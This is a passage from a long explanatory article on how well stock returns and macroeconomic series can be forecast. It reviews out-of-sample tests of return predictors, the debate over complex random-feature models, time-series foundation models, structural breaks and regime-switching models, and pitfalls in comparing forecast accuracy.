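They also tried a "kitchen sink" regression with nearly all of these at once, and a procedure that switched each year to whichever combination had forecast best so far.

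Welch and Goyal made each forecast using only the data an investor would have had at the time. Starting with 20 years of data, they regressed each year's premium on the previous year's value of the predictor, then used the result to forecast the following year's premium. The benchmark was the historical average premium up to that date. They then added the new year to the data, re-estimated the regression and the average, and made the next forecast.

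The table shows some of their annual results. They adjusted the R² values for the number of coefficients in each model.

| Predictor | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R², all years | Out-of-sample R², 1976–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 0.5% | −2.1% | −15.1% |
| Earnings-price ratio | 1.1% | −1.8% | −6.0% |
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.2% | −1.7% | −29.3% |
| Investment-capital ratio | 6.6% | −1.8% | −18.0% |
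| Net share issuance | 8.2% | −5.1% | −8.6% |
| Shares as a proportion of all new financing | 9.2% | 2.0% | −15.3% |

Only the last of these predictors beat the historical average by a statistically significant margin, and it did so because of the recession of 1973 to 1975. During that recession, the S&P 500 fell from 108 to 64 in less than a year and then recovered most of the loss. Many other models also depended on those years for their apparent success, and none did well in the next three decades.

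The more complicated methods did worse. The kitchen sink regression had an in-sample R² of 13.8%, but its typical out-of-sample error was about six percentage points a year larger than the historical average's. The switching procedure had an out-of-sample R² of −22.5%. In an earlier version of the article, Goyal and Welch (2004) concluded that none of the variables would have helped a real investor and that most would have done harm.

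Cay is an example of look-ahead contamination. Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson, who created it, estimated its weights on wealth and income from the full sample. With those weights, cay had an out-of-sample R² of 16.8% in Welch and Goyal's annual test. When Welch and Goyal estimated the weights only from data available at each date, the R² dropped to −4.3%.

*On the Out-of-Sample Predictability of Stock Market Returns* (Guo, 2006) combined cay with stock volatility to forecast quarterly returns from 1968 to 2002. The R² was 11.9% with weights estimated from the full sample, but 0.04% with weights estimated in real time and consumption data that arrived a quarter late. For 1976 to 2002, the same real-time method had an R² of −4.6%. Guo argued that the real-time test was too strict because investors might have known the right weights from other sources. Such knowledge could explain how investors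 set prices, but it wouldn't help a forecaster who has to estimate the weights.

Cochrane and others objected that out-of-sample tests often miss real predictability because they use less data than a regression on the full sample. Welch and Goyal replied that a lack of data should make forecasts bad early on and better later, but the models they tested forecast better early on and worse later. Welch and Goyal also simulated data in which the book-to-market ratio was a stable predictor. When the regression was significant in sample, it also passed the out-of-sample test 67% of the time, and it never did as badly as it had on the real data.

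Some results were better at other horizons. For five-year returns, the investment-capital ratio had an out-of-sample R² of 13% over all years and 28% over the last 30. In 1997, it predicted a five-year premium of about −1%, while the historical average predicted 31%, and the actual premium was −23%. But thirty years contain only six non-overlapping five-year periods, and Welch and Goyal hesitated to recommend the model.

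### Ruling out implausible forecasts

Campbell and Thompson thought that the hypothetical investor in Welch and Goyal's study trusted regressions too readily. A regression on a few decades of data sometimes predicts that stocks will return less than Treasury bills, or estimates that a predictor has the opposite effect from the one theory suggests. A sensible investor would reject such results, so Campbell and Thompson replaced negative forecasts of the premium over Treasury bills with zero and used the historical average whenever a slope had the wrong sign.

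Welch and Goyal applied both rules to their monthly data. The rule about signs rarely mattered, but the rule about negative forecasts replaced many forecasts, including 54% of those from the dividend yield.

| Predictor | Monthly out-of-sample R² | With both restrictions | Gain to an investor, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term bond yield | −0.80% | 0.26% | 0.06% |
| Dividend-price ratio | −0.30% | 0.17% | −0.10% |
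| Treasury bill rate | −0.08% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Shares as a proportion of all new financing | 0.14% | 0.30% | 0.14% |
| Gap between long and short interest rates | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.14% |
| Book-to-market ratio | −3.28% | −2.23% | −0.22% |

The last column shows the extra riskless return that an investor would value as much as the forecasts, assuming a risk aversion of 3 and at most 150% of the portfolio in stocks. A gain of 0.14% a month is about 1.7% a year before trading costs. Forecasts based on the dividend-price ratio had a positive R² but would have made this investor worse off, so even a correctly measured improvement in accuracy does not guarantee better investment results.

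The restrictions are reasonable, but they happened to suit the period. Many models predicted low returns in the 1980s and 1990s, when stocks did very well, so replacing a negative forecast with zero brought it closer to the actual return. Ten predictors still had a negative R² after the restrictions. Welch and Goyal found four predictors that were significant both in and out of sample, and a fifth, the gap between long and short interest rates, came close.

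### Averaging many weak forecasts

In 2010, David Rapach, Jack Strauss and Guofu Zhou took 15 of Welch and Goyal's predictors, made a separate forecast of the quarterly premium with each, and averaged the 15 forecasts. The combined forecast had an out-of-sample R² of 3.58% for 1965 to 2005 and 1.19% for 1976 to 2005, although most of the single forecasts were less accurate than the historical average.

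Averaging the forecasts works because their errors partly cancel. If each of the 15 forecasts typically misses the best possible one by 2 percentage points, it adds 4 to the mean squared error. That is about 6% of the variance of quarterly returns if quarterly volatility is 8 points. If the misses are unrelated, the average of the 15 adds only 4/15, or about 0.4% of the variance. In practice, the gain is smaller because many of the predictors depend on the same share prices, so their forecasts have similar errors.

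Averaging also keeps the forecast close to the historical average, because it divides each predictor's estimated effect by fifteen. The kitchen sink regression used much the same information but applied every predictor's estimated effect in full.

Campbell and Thompson's formula implies that a quarterly R² of 3.58% would roughly double an investor's average excess return, and that an R² of 1.19% would raise it by about a third. The 3.58% figure depends on the years from 1965 to 1975, which include the recession that made so many of the single predictors look better.

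### Forty-six predictors through 2021

Economists kept proposing new predictors after 2008. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov tested 29 of these from 26 articles, along with the original 17, in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2024), using data to the end of 2021. Their samples included the data originally used to find each predictor, which should have made the test easier to pass.

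More than a third of the 29 new variables failed in sample and half of the rest failed out of sample, leaving fewer than ten that passed both tests.

An earlier draft, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, lists the results for each variable using data to 2020. The sentiment index that had an out-of-sample R² of 1.23% in its original article scored −1.24%, and cay scored −11.6%. The table shows four of the variables that passed both tests and gives a range where the draft reports two versions of a test.

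| Predictor | Horizon | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | Month | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Investment-capital ratio | Quarter | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Growth in consumer spending | Year | 6.4–11.9% | 4.9–6.9% |
| Company accruals | Year | 9.6–12.8% | 12.5–16.7% |

Accruals are profits that companies have recorded but not yet received in cash. If they predicted annual market returns with an R² of 16.7%, an investor's Sharpe ratio would rise from 0.38 to about 0.61, a large but not impossible increase. The evidence is thin, though, because the accounting data go back only to the 1960s and provide just a few dozen annual forecasts. It is also puzzling that high accruals across all companies came before high market returns, since single companies with high accruals tend to have low returns later.

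Some of these survivors may have been lucky, since two or three of 46 useless predictors would usually pass a test at the 5% level. The investment-capital ratio is less likely than most to be a fluke, because Cochrane proposed it in 1991 and there have since been three decades of new data to test it on. But its annual forecasts were less accurate than the historical average in the 2005 data, so its success seems to depend on the forecast horizon.

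### Thousands of random features

These tests mostly used simple linear regressions. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argued that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that forecasters should use models with far more coefficients than observations.

Economists usually expect such a model to fail because it can fit every past return exactly, including the noise. *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022), a set of slides on the same research, explains why it may not. If a model has as many coefficients as observations, only one set of coefficients fits the data exactly, and it is usually extreme. With many more coefficients, countless sets fit exactly, and the researcher can choose the one with the smallest coefficients, which produces forecasts that vary much less.

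The method has three steps.

1. Take 15 predictors, 14 of them from Welch and Goyal's data, plus last month's return. Add them up with random weights and take the sine and cosine of the sum. Repeat this with new random weights until there are 12,000 of these "random features."
2. Fit a linear regression of monthly returns on all 12,000 features, using only the last 12 months. The regression minimizes the squared error plus a penalty z times the sum of the squared coefficients. This is called ridge regression, and a larger z shrinks the coefficients toward zero.
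3. Forecast the next month, and hold more stocks when the forecast is higher.

From 1926 to 2020, this strategy had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4, and most of its return did not come from holding the market. It almost never bet on a fall, and it sold nearly all its stocks before 14 of 15 recessions. Kelly and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to sell stocks before recessions.

This claim was surprising because detecting even a good predictor of monthly returns normally takes decades of data, and the model used only 12 months. According to *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025), at least six papers had challenged the result by August 2025.

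### Nagel's explanation

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what the model does when there is almost no penalty. Its forecast is a weighted average of the last 12 returns. The weights depend on how closely the predictors in each past month resemble the current ones, which he measured by

exp(−2 × distance²)

where distance is the gap between the two sets of predictors. The full formula also adjusts for how much the past months resemble one another.

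Most of the predictors, such as the dividend yield, change slowly, so recent months look most like the present. If the distance is 0.3 for last month and 1 for a month near the start of the window, the similarities are 0.84 and 0.14. The forecast is therefore mostly an average of recent returns, and the strategy buys after stocks have risen, which traders call momentum.

If the predictors become twice as volatile, the distances double and the similarities fall to 0.49 and almost zero, so the forecast shrinks and the strategy holds fewer stocks. Predictors are often volatile around recessions, so the strategy sells then even though the method has not found any relationship between recessions and returns.

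Nagel built a much simpler strategy to check this. It averages the last 12 monthly returns, with weights that decline linearly from 15% for the latest month to 1% for the oldest, and divides by the recent variance of the predictors. Its information ratio (the return not explained by the market, divided by the volatility of that return) was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the 12,000-feature model. After accounting for the simple strategy, the complex model had no statistically significant extra return.

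He then altered the data so that low returns tended to follow high ones. A model that learned from its data should have changed its behavior, but this one kept buying after gains and lost money. In another test, he removed most of the predictive content from the 15 predictors but kept their persistence and volatility, and the strategy did almost as well as before.

Both momentum strategies made almost all their gains before about 1980, so the pattern that rewarded the complex model may no longer exist.

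### Does complexity help at all?

*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why forecasts can improve as a model grows even if the data contain no signal. In a simplified case with unrelated features and almost no penalty, the error from fitting noise is the variance of returns divided by (P/T − 1), where P is the number of features and T the number of months. Fitting noise doubles the squared error when there are twice as many features as months, but adds only 0.1% when there are a thousand times as many. The largest model does best because its forecast is closest to a simple average.

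The 12,000-feature model's out-of-sample R² for 1931 to 2020, measured against the mean of the same 12 months of returns, was about −1% without a penalty and about zero with a large one. A procedure that used the data to choose the penalty each month picked the largest one available 48% of the time, which turns the model into that average.

The 12-month average should have been an easy benchmark to beat. If returns are unpredictable, forecasting with a 12-month average adds 1/12, or about 8%, to the squared error, while using an average of several decades adds almost nothing. A model that can't beat the 12-month average is therefore unlikely to beat the usual historical average, unless momentum makes recent returns unusually informative.

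Guo and colleagues found that investing according to the 12-month average had a higher Sharpe ratio than holding the market from 1931 to 1974 (0.52 versus 0.46), but a lower one from 1975 to 2020 (0.35 versus 0.56). When they replaced the features with blocks from randomly chosen other dates, about two-thirds of the scrambled versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the real one.

Kelly and Malamud (2025) replied in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or empirical findings. They distinguished a model's number of coefficients from its effective complexity, which the penalty reduces, and discussed how complex models learn from small samples. They also objected to a test by Daniel Buncic, who found that larger models no longer did better when he averaged the forecasts from many sets of random features before measuring accuracy. According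 to Nagel, they argued that an average of many small models is itself a complex model.

That is a fair answer to Buncic, but it does not explain why the strategy does so well with scrambled predictors or why it still bets on momentum when that loses money. The theory may still be right that a large model is better when returns depend on predictors in a complicated way and there is enough data to learn how. Nagel found the same mechanical momentum with five-year and ten-year windows, so enough data probably means at least several decades.

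### Pretrained time-series models

Time-series foundation models, such as Chronos-2 in the MACROCAST test, seem to avoid the shortage of data because a forecaster can apply them to a new series without estimating anything (zero-shot forecasting). *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three of these models beat every statistical and neural baseline it lists on GIFT-Eval, a general forecasting benchmark.

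Time series foundation models do much worse on stock returns. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) tests Chronos and Google's TimesFM, then eleven other models to check whether the poor results were specific to those two. Some ranked stocks fairly well despite forecasting returns poorly. But training on general data did not reliably produce good results across models, periods and measures of accuracy.

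*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) describes similar findings by other researchers. On 5,000 Chinese stocks, foundation models did not beat simple volatility benchmarks. On the hourly returns of 1,000 stocks, foundation models produced nearly flat forecasts and ranked the stocks badly. The researchers called this "forecast collapse" and attributed it partly to low predictability.

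Even the best possible forecast of returns would vary very little, so flat forecasts are not a fault in themselves. The bad ranking is a more serious problem, because a forecast with any useful signal should rank the better-performing stocks slightly higher on average.

Training a model on series such as electricity use or retail sales is also unlikely to help it much in forecasting a stock index. Those series have obvious trends and seasonal patterns, but few patterns that obvious remain in stock prices because traders exploit them.

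### The M6 competition

Most of these studies test methods on past data, when the researchers already know the outcomes. The M6 competition, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues ran from March 2022 to February 2023, avoided this problem by scoring forecasts live. Every four weeks, teams submitted forecasts and a portfolio for 50 large US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds.

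The teams forecast the probability that each asset's return would fall in the top fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on, not whether the market would rise. The benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 20%, for an average score of 0.16, where lower is better. Only about a quarter of the 163 teams beat it over the year, and the best team's score was about 2% lower than the benchmark's.

A team could have gained that much without being able to predict which assets would do well. A volatile stock is more likely than a calm fund to end up in either the top or the bottom fifth. If it has a 30% chance of landing in each, a forecaster who knows this can expect a score 2.4% better than the benchmark's on that asset. So even the winning margin may mostly reflect skill at forecasting volatility.

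Fewer than a third of the teams beat the benchmark portfolio, and a team's forecasting accuracy had little connection to its investment results. Twelve rounds over one year are too few to rule out skill, but the contest gave no sign that anyone had a powerful method that researchers had overlooked.

### Gains in recessions

The methods that have held up best stay close to the historical average. Campbell and Thompson discarded extreme forecasts, and Rapach and his coauthors reduced their influence by averaging forecasts together. The single variables that held up also tend to be measures of the economy, such as business investment and consumer spending. Returns were higher after companies had invested little and households had slowed their spending.

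This would make sense if investors demand a higher return in bad times or become too pessimistic. It also means most of the gains come around recessions. Sam Henkel, Spencer Martin and Federico Nardari reported in 2011 that dividend yields and short-term interest rates had almost no power to forecast returns in the G7 countries during expansions, but considerable power during recessions. Rapach and his coauthors also found that their averaged forecasts gained most when economic growth was weak.

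The US was in recession for about 14% of the months between 1948 and 2020. If the variance of returns doubles in those months, a method with an R² of 4% in recessions and zero otherwise will have an R² of about 1% overall. An investor who adopted it in 2010 would have gained nothing from it until the two-month recession of 2020.

Those 73 years included only twelve recessions, so a method that made 876 monthly forecasts may in effect have been tested about a dozen times. One unusual episode can then decide the result, as the recession of 1973 to 1975 did for many of Welch and Goyal's predictors.

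## What do regime changes do to each kind of forecast?

A regime change, or structural break, is a lasting shift in a series' mean, its volatility or its relation to other variables. For example, a relation that held in the 1970s may have ended by the 1990s, and a forecaster who still relies on it can do worse than one who never knew about it. Breaks in economic data often become visible within months, but a change in the average stock return can stay hidden for decades.

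### How long a shift stays hidden

Suppose the mean of a series with standard deviation σ shifts by δ. After n periods, the average of the new observations has a standard error of σ/√n. The shift is therefore as large as two standard errors when

n = (2σ/δ)²

| Shift in the mean | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Equity premium falls by 5 points a year, with 16% volatility | 41 years |
| Equity premium falls by 2.6 points a year, with 16% volatility | 151 years |
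| Monthly payroll growth shifts by one standard deviation | 4 months |
| Monthly payroll growth shifts by half a standard deviation | 16 months |

If the premium had dropped from 6% to 1% in 1985, a forecaster who looked only at average returns would have had an even chance of noticing by 2026. This is optimistic, because the formula assumes the forecaster knows the old mean and the date of the break. It also treats successive observations as independent, which is more accurate for returns than for payrolls. If payroll growth has a φ of 0.5, noticing a change takes about twelve months instead of four.

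A change in volatility is much easier to detect than a change in the average return. If daily volatility doubles, the average squared return is two standard errors above its old level after about 14 trading days.

Forecasters can sometimes detect breaks sooner by studying many stocks at once. Smith and Timmermann used this approach to find breaks in return prediction models with little delay, and their forecasts were significantly more accurate than those from existing methods. But pooling can't remove the noise that all stocks share, so it helps less with a fall in the premium on the whole market than with breaks that affect companies differently.

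### When to discard old data

After a break, old data bias an estimate toward a mean that no longer applies. Discarding them removes the bias but leaves fewer observations, which raises the variance of the estimate. With n₁ observations from before the break and n₂ from after it, the expected squared error in estimating the new mean is

- with all the data: (n₁δ / (n₁ + n₂))² + σ² / (n₁ + n₂)
- with only the new data: σ² / n₂

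When the mean of a series shifts, averaging all the data gives better forecasts than averaging only the data since the shift as long as δ² is less than σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where δ is the size of the shift, σ is the standard deviation of the series around its mean, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations before and after the shift. If the equity premium falls by five percentage points after 50 years of returns, then for the first 12 years after the fall, even a forecaster who knew exactly when it happened would do better to average all the returns. If mean payroll growth shifts by one standard deviation, the new data alone give better forecasts from the second month.

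In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) derived the same trade-off for regressions. Forecasters should keep more of the old data when the break is small, when few observations have followed it, or when the signal is weak compared with the noise. All three usually apply to stock returns. Since nobody knows the date and size of a break in advance, Pesaran and Timmermann proposed averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths.

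Standard statistical tests check whether a break occurred, but not whether allowing for it would improve a forecast. Boot and Pick designed a test for this in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (2019). If the date of the break is known, the usual test requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors, while theirs requires about 2.65. In the database that supplied MACROCAST's 123 series, the standard test detected two to three times as many breaks as theirs did. Allowing only for the breaks their test detected also produced smaller forecast errors on average.

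By contrast, Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) found that breaks were important for forecasting in the vast majority of 60 macroeconomic series. No method of handling them was consistently best, but simple rolling windows, which use only the most recent years, often did well.

Persistence limits short-run forecast errors after a regime change. Suppose an unemployment rate's long-run average has risen from 5% to 7%, the rate is now 7%, and φ is 0.9 a month. A forecaster who still uses the old average will predict 6.8% for next month, which is only slightly too low, but 5.6% for a year ahead, which is a much larger error. Last month's stock return does not limit the error in this way, because it contains almost no information about the new mean.

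### Markov-switching models

In 1989, the economist James Hamilton applied what are now called Markov-switching models to US recessions. These models assume that a series moves between a few states, such as a calm market and a turbulent one, each with its own mean or volatility. Transition probabilities give the chance of moving from one state to another. Forecasters can't observe the state, so they estimate its probability from the data.

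Suppose daily volatility is 0.7% in a calm market and 2% in a turbulent one. A calm market has a 99% chance of staying calm the next day, and a turbulent one has a 96% chance of staying turbulent.

1. Yesterday, the forecaster put the probability of turbulence at 10%. Before any news arrives, the probability for today is 0.10 × 0.96 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 10.5%.
2. The index falls by 3%. Such a fall is about 1,100 times as likely in a turbulent market as in a calm one.
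3. Combining the two by Bayes' rule raises the probability of turbulence to 99%. This is the filtered probability, which uses only data up to today.
4. The volatility forecast, which was 0.93% for today, becomes 1.96% for tomorrow.

One bad day is enough to reveal the new regime, and the forecast remains useful because turbulence lasts 25 trading days on average.

The method works much less well for mean returns. Suppose the expected return is 1% a month in a good state and −1% in a bad one, volatility is 4.6% a month in both, and each state lasts a year on average. If a forecaster starts with a 50% probability of being in the bad state, a monthly fall of 4.6% raises it to only 61%. A forecaster who knew next month's state would have an R² of 4.5%, but one who had only past returns would have an R² of about 0.4%, even if they knew the means and transition probabilities exactly.

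In practice, forecasters must also estimate the average return in each state. If a fifth of the months in a 60-year sample are turbulent, with a monthly volatility of 7%, the estimate for the turbulent state has a standard error of 0.58 percentage points a month, which is more than the equity premium in a normal month. Investors would also sell once a bad state became obvious, and the lower prices would restore a reasonable expected return.

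Recessions are easier to identify than regimes in stock returns. In Hamilton's estimates for 1951 to 1984, US output grew by about 1.2% a quarter in one state and shrank by about 0.4% in the other, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 points around each mean. The two means are about two standard deviations apart, compared with less than half a standard deviation in the example of monthly returns.

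### Unstable predictors of returns

The relations between stock returns and their predictors have often changed. In *How Stable are Financial Prediction Models?*, Paye and Timmermann (2002) examined regressions of stock returns on the dividend yield, the Treasury bill rate, the gap between long and short interest rates, and the extra yield on risky bonds. They found breaks in these relations for the vast majority of their portfolios, which covered US stocks grouped by size and industry, and 18 international markets. In the US data, the most common break dates were 1966, 1974, 1983 and 1990.

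Different predictors failed at different times. The effect of the Treasury bill rate changed in the first three of those years, while in 1990 the effects of the dividend yield and the extra yield on risky bonds changed. A forecaster who had learned from the earlier breaks to distrust the Treasury bill rate would not have been ready for the one in 1990.

Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh (2006) argued in *Reconciling the Return Predictability Evidence* that the dividend yield had kept its relation to returns but that its normal level had fallen. They regressed annual US returns on the logarithm of the yield. The slope was 0.235 for both 1927 to 1991 and 1992 to 2004, but only 0.094 for the whole period. The average yield was about 58% lower after 1991. A single regression therefore treats almost all the later years as times when stocks were expensive, and it fits neither period well.

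Measuring the yield relative to its average in each period raised the R² for annual returns to 10%, more than twice its original value. With two breaks, in 1954 and 1994, the R² reached 22%.

These are results with hindsight. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh also forecast each year's return from 1946 on, giving the investor different amounts of information.

| What the investor knew about the 1991 break | Typical error in the annual return |
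|---|---|
| Only data available at the time | 16.5–16.8 points |
| The normal yield before and after, but not the date | 15.9 points |
| Both the date and the normal yields | 15.6 points |

The forecasts in the first row were slightly worse than the historical average, while those in the other two rows were better. Estimating the new level from a few years of data was a bigger problem than timing the shift. An investor who knew the two normal levels would have thought by 1995 that the shift had probably happened. But with a slope of 0.235, misjudging the normal yield by about 20% changes the forecast for next year's return by almost five percentage points, nearly as much as the entire premium.

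Hindsight may also have made the yield look more useful than it was. A yield above the average for a period that extends into the future will tend to fall, and yields often fall because prices rise. The later period also has only 13 annual returns. The bias formula from the previous section gives a bias of roughly 0.2 for a slope estimated from so few returns, so the close match between the two periods is weaker evidence than it looks.

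When such a break lowers the true expected return, it also raises the historical average used as the benchmark. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh calculated that a fall of 2.6 percentage points in the expected annual return could explain the lower dividend yield since 1991. Investors who accept lower returns first bid up prices, which in this case would more than double relative to dividends. That rise would add about 1.7 percentage points a year to a 50-year average of log returns.

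Normal levels may also drift instead of jumping. Calonaci, Kapetanios and Price (2022) found that, for US returns from 1952 to 2019, allowing for smooth changes in the predictors tended to give better forecasts than allowing for sudden shifts, including those in Markov-switching models.

### Pockets of predictability

Some economists think returns are predictable only for short periods, because investors who find a pattern trade on it until it disappears. Timmermann (2008), in *Elusive return predictability*, found that most forecasting models did poorly most of the time but had short periods of modest success.

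Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2023), in *Pockets of Predictability*, claimed to have found such episodes in US data. Their method had three steps.

1. Every day, forecast the market's return with a regression that uses only recent years, giving the latest data the most weight.
2. Compare the squared errors of these forecasts with those of the historical average.
3. If the regression has been doing better lately, call the present a "pocket" and use its forecast. Otherwise, use the historical average.

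Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2024) found in *Pockets of Predictability: A Replication* that the code for the third step used data from both before and after each date. The decision to trust the regression in March could therefore depend on how well it forecast returns in April. They concluded that correcting this look-ahead bias invalidated most of the findings.

In *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*, Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024) acknowledged the error. With the corrected code, they found many more pockets, some only a day long, and the evidence of predictability often disappeared. They restored their main results by giving two-thirds of the weight in each forecast to a return of zero and ignoring pockets shorter than 21 trading days. But only 11 of the 54 pockets they found with the dividend yield passed their own test for flukes.

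*The Devil in the Details* (Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19,440 versions of the revised method by varying nine choices. Most versions were not significantly more accurate than the historical average. One trading strategy had earned 4.51% a year beyond what its exposure to the market explained. Pulling its forecasts toward the historical average instead of toward zero reduced this to 1.05%. Between 1990 and 2016, trading costs of 0.1% were enough to remove any significant gain.

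Some of the 19,440 versions are less sensible than others, so the share that failed is not the probability that pockets are not real. But the historical average is at least as reasonable a target as zero, and a strong pattern should not depend so heavily on that choice. Pockets may exist, but nobody has shown convincingly that investors can recognize them in time.

### Regimes defined by the yield curve

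Forecasters can avoid estimating hidden states if they define regimes by something observable. *The Aligned Economic Index & the State-Switching Model* (Aarab, 2019) uses the gap between ten-year and three-month US interest rates. If the gap was zero or negative at any time in the previous nine months, the market is in a "down state," and the regression uses different coefficients.

Aarab combined 16 standard predictors into one index. Between 1980 and 2017, its monthly out-of-sample R² was 2.60% with fixed coefficients and 4.12% with coefficients that switched between states. Most of the improvement came in down states, where the R² rose from −7.86% to 1.68%.

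*Switching between states and the COVID-19 turbulence* (Aarab, 2020) extends the data to September 2020. Forecasts from models with fixed coefficients would have led an investor to borrow to hold about 150% of the portfolio in stocks when the 2007 recession began, and to reduce stock holdings late and erratically in the pandemic. An investor would have been willing to pay about 5.5% of the portfolio a year, after trading costs, for forecasts from models with switching coefficients.

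An R² of 4.12% would more than double the market's Sharpe ratio, which is a reason to doubt it. The test period, which ended in 2017, included only five recessions. Economists did not widely treat the yield curve as a recession signal until the late 1980s, so an investor in 1980 would have had little reason to choose this rule. The rule also did poorly after the test period. Short rates were above long rates from late 2022 to late 2024, but the US had no recession and the S&P 500 rose by about half.

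### The Great Moderation

From about 1984, US output growth became roughly half as volatile as before, and inflation also became less volatile. Economists call this the Great Moderation. Forecast errors shrank, but models lost much of their advantage over naive forecasts.

Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian reported in 2001 that, since 1984, models based on unemployment had predicted inflation no better than assuming that the next year's inflation would equal the past year's. In 2006, Antonello D'Agostino, Domenico Giannone and Paolo Surico found a similar loss of advantage over simple forecasts for several measures of inflation and economic activity, among statistical models, professional forecasters and the Federal Reserve's staff.

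The series must also have become less persistent or less closely related to one another, because smaller shocks alone can't explain this. If every shock were half as large, the model's errors and the benchmark's would both halve, leaving their ratio unchanged.

Stock and Watson found that lasting movements in inflation had shrunk much more than temporary ones, which fits the earlier example of a central bank that offsets foreseeable disturbances. A forecaster who still relied on data from the 1970s would have expected each rise in inflation to last longer than it did, while one who relied on data from the calm decades was badly prepared for the rise in 2021.

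### The pandemic

In March 2020, the break in the US economy was obvious without a statistical test, because new weekly claims for unemployment insurance jumped from about 280,000 to 3.3 million. Economists still could not tell how far employment would fall or when it would recover. They expected a loss of about 8 million jobs in May, but the government reported a gain of 2.5 million.

The extreme figures also distorted models that forecasters estimated afterward. Suppose monthly payroll growth normally has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Over 60 years, the squared deviations add up to about 29. April 2020 alone, when employment fell by about 13.5%, adds more than 180. A partial recovery began in May, so including these months in an AR(1) could reduce an estimated φ of 0.5 to almost zero, even though employment may behave much as before in normal times.

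Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song found that a standard model produced reasonable forecasts when they estimated it without the worst months. Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri instead kept those months but allowed for much larger shocks in them. They accepted that dropping the data could be adequate for estimating coefficients, but warned that it would make forecasts look too certain.

Neural networks trained on many kinds of series may cope better with regime changes. Carriero and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison in which Chronos-2 beat a Bayesian vector autoregression on average, with the largest advantage in crises. Its advantage could be smaller in a new crisis if its training data included some of the crises in the comparison.

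Stock returns for 2020 as a whole were unremarkable. The S&P 500 fell by 34% in less than five weeks but regained its peak in August, and it returned about 18% for the year, including dividends. A January forecast of 10%, the long-run average, would have been eight points too low, or half of a normal year's volatility. Economists had expected US output to grow by about 2% that year. Instead it fell by more than 2%, so their error was several times its usual size.

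## When is it fair to compare forecast accuracy across the two domains?

Forecast accuracy in the two domains is comparable only when both forecasts concern changes instead of levels, look equally far ahead, use only information available when they were made, and are judged against a suitable benchmark. Ignoring any of these conditions can hide the gap between the domains or reverse it. In 2020, during the pandemic, a forecast of average stock returns missed by more percentage points than economists' forecasts of output growth, but only the error on output was unusually large.

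### Index levels and returns

A forecaster who uses yesterday's index level as today's forecast will seem almost perfect if judged on levels. Suppose the logarithm of an index follows a random walk without drift for T trading days, with daily shocks of variance σ².

1. Repeating yesterday's value misses by the day's shock, so the squared errors add up to about Tσ².
2. The log level wanders far from its average over the period. Its squared deviations from that average add up to about T²σ²/6.
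3. The R² is therefore about 1 − 6/T.

Using the previous day's index level as the forecast gives an R² of 99.8% for levels over 2,500 days, or about ten years. These forecasts predict a return of zero every day, and their R² for returns is zero. Doubling the number of days would raise the R² for levels to 99.9% without improving the forecasts.

In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) tested whether more complicated methods could beat this one. They forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500 with five linear regressions and 24 recurrent neural network designs, which process several days of data in sequence. The inputs included recent price trends, expected volatility, the unemployment rate and the federal funds rate. They trained each network design 30 times on data from 2006 to 2021, then averaged its errors over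 966 later trading days.

| Forecast | Root mean squared error, index points | Correlation with the actual level | R² against no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 53.16 | 0.9973 | 0% |
| Best neural network | 53.97 | 0.9972 | −3% |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 | 0.9971 | −6% |
| Worst neural network | 58.79 | 0.9967 | −22% |

On average, none of the methods beat the no-change forecast. The correlations barely distinguish the best network from the worst. The no-change forecast's squared correlation is 99.5%, about what the formula predicts for a random walk of 966 days.

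Sitaula and Opitz also averaged the forecasts of ten networks and compared the result with the no-change forecast using the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average difference between two forecasts' squared errors is larger than chance would explain. The difference wasn't larger than that for either of the two designs they tried (p-values of 0.18 and 0.25). The networks failed to beat the no-change forecast, but the test doesn't prove that they were worse.

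Other researchers have reported much smaller errors on this kind of task. Sitaula and Opitz blame three common practices. Some researchers smooth the index before scoring forecasts, which removes much of the unpredictable daily movement and can lower the reported error by 10 to 20 points. Some train the same network many times and report only the best run, which can take off another 1 to 3 points. In the benchmark itself, one run of a single-layer vanilla RNN, the simplest type of network, had an error of 52.99, slightly better than the no-change forecast, but no single-layer vanilla RNN design averaged less than 56. Many studies also leave out the no-change forecast, so readers can't tell whether an error of 50 points is good or bad.

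By one estimate, these practices can lower the reported error from about 55 points to 34. A no-change forecast has an error of 53, so an error of 34 would imply an R² of 59% for daily index changes, whereas the best models explain 1% or 2% of monthly returns.

Forecast accuracy for economic levels can also mislead. The US has roughly 160 million payroll jobs, and the total usually changes by about 0.1% a month, so a forecast that repeats last month's total is very accurate. Few people would be impressed by it, because economists normally quote the monthly change.

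### Tolerance bands

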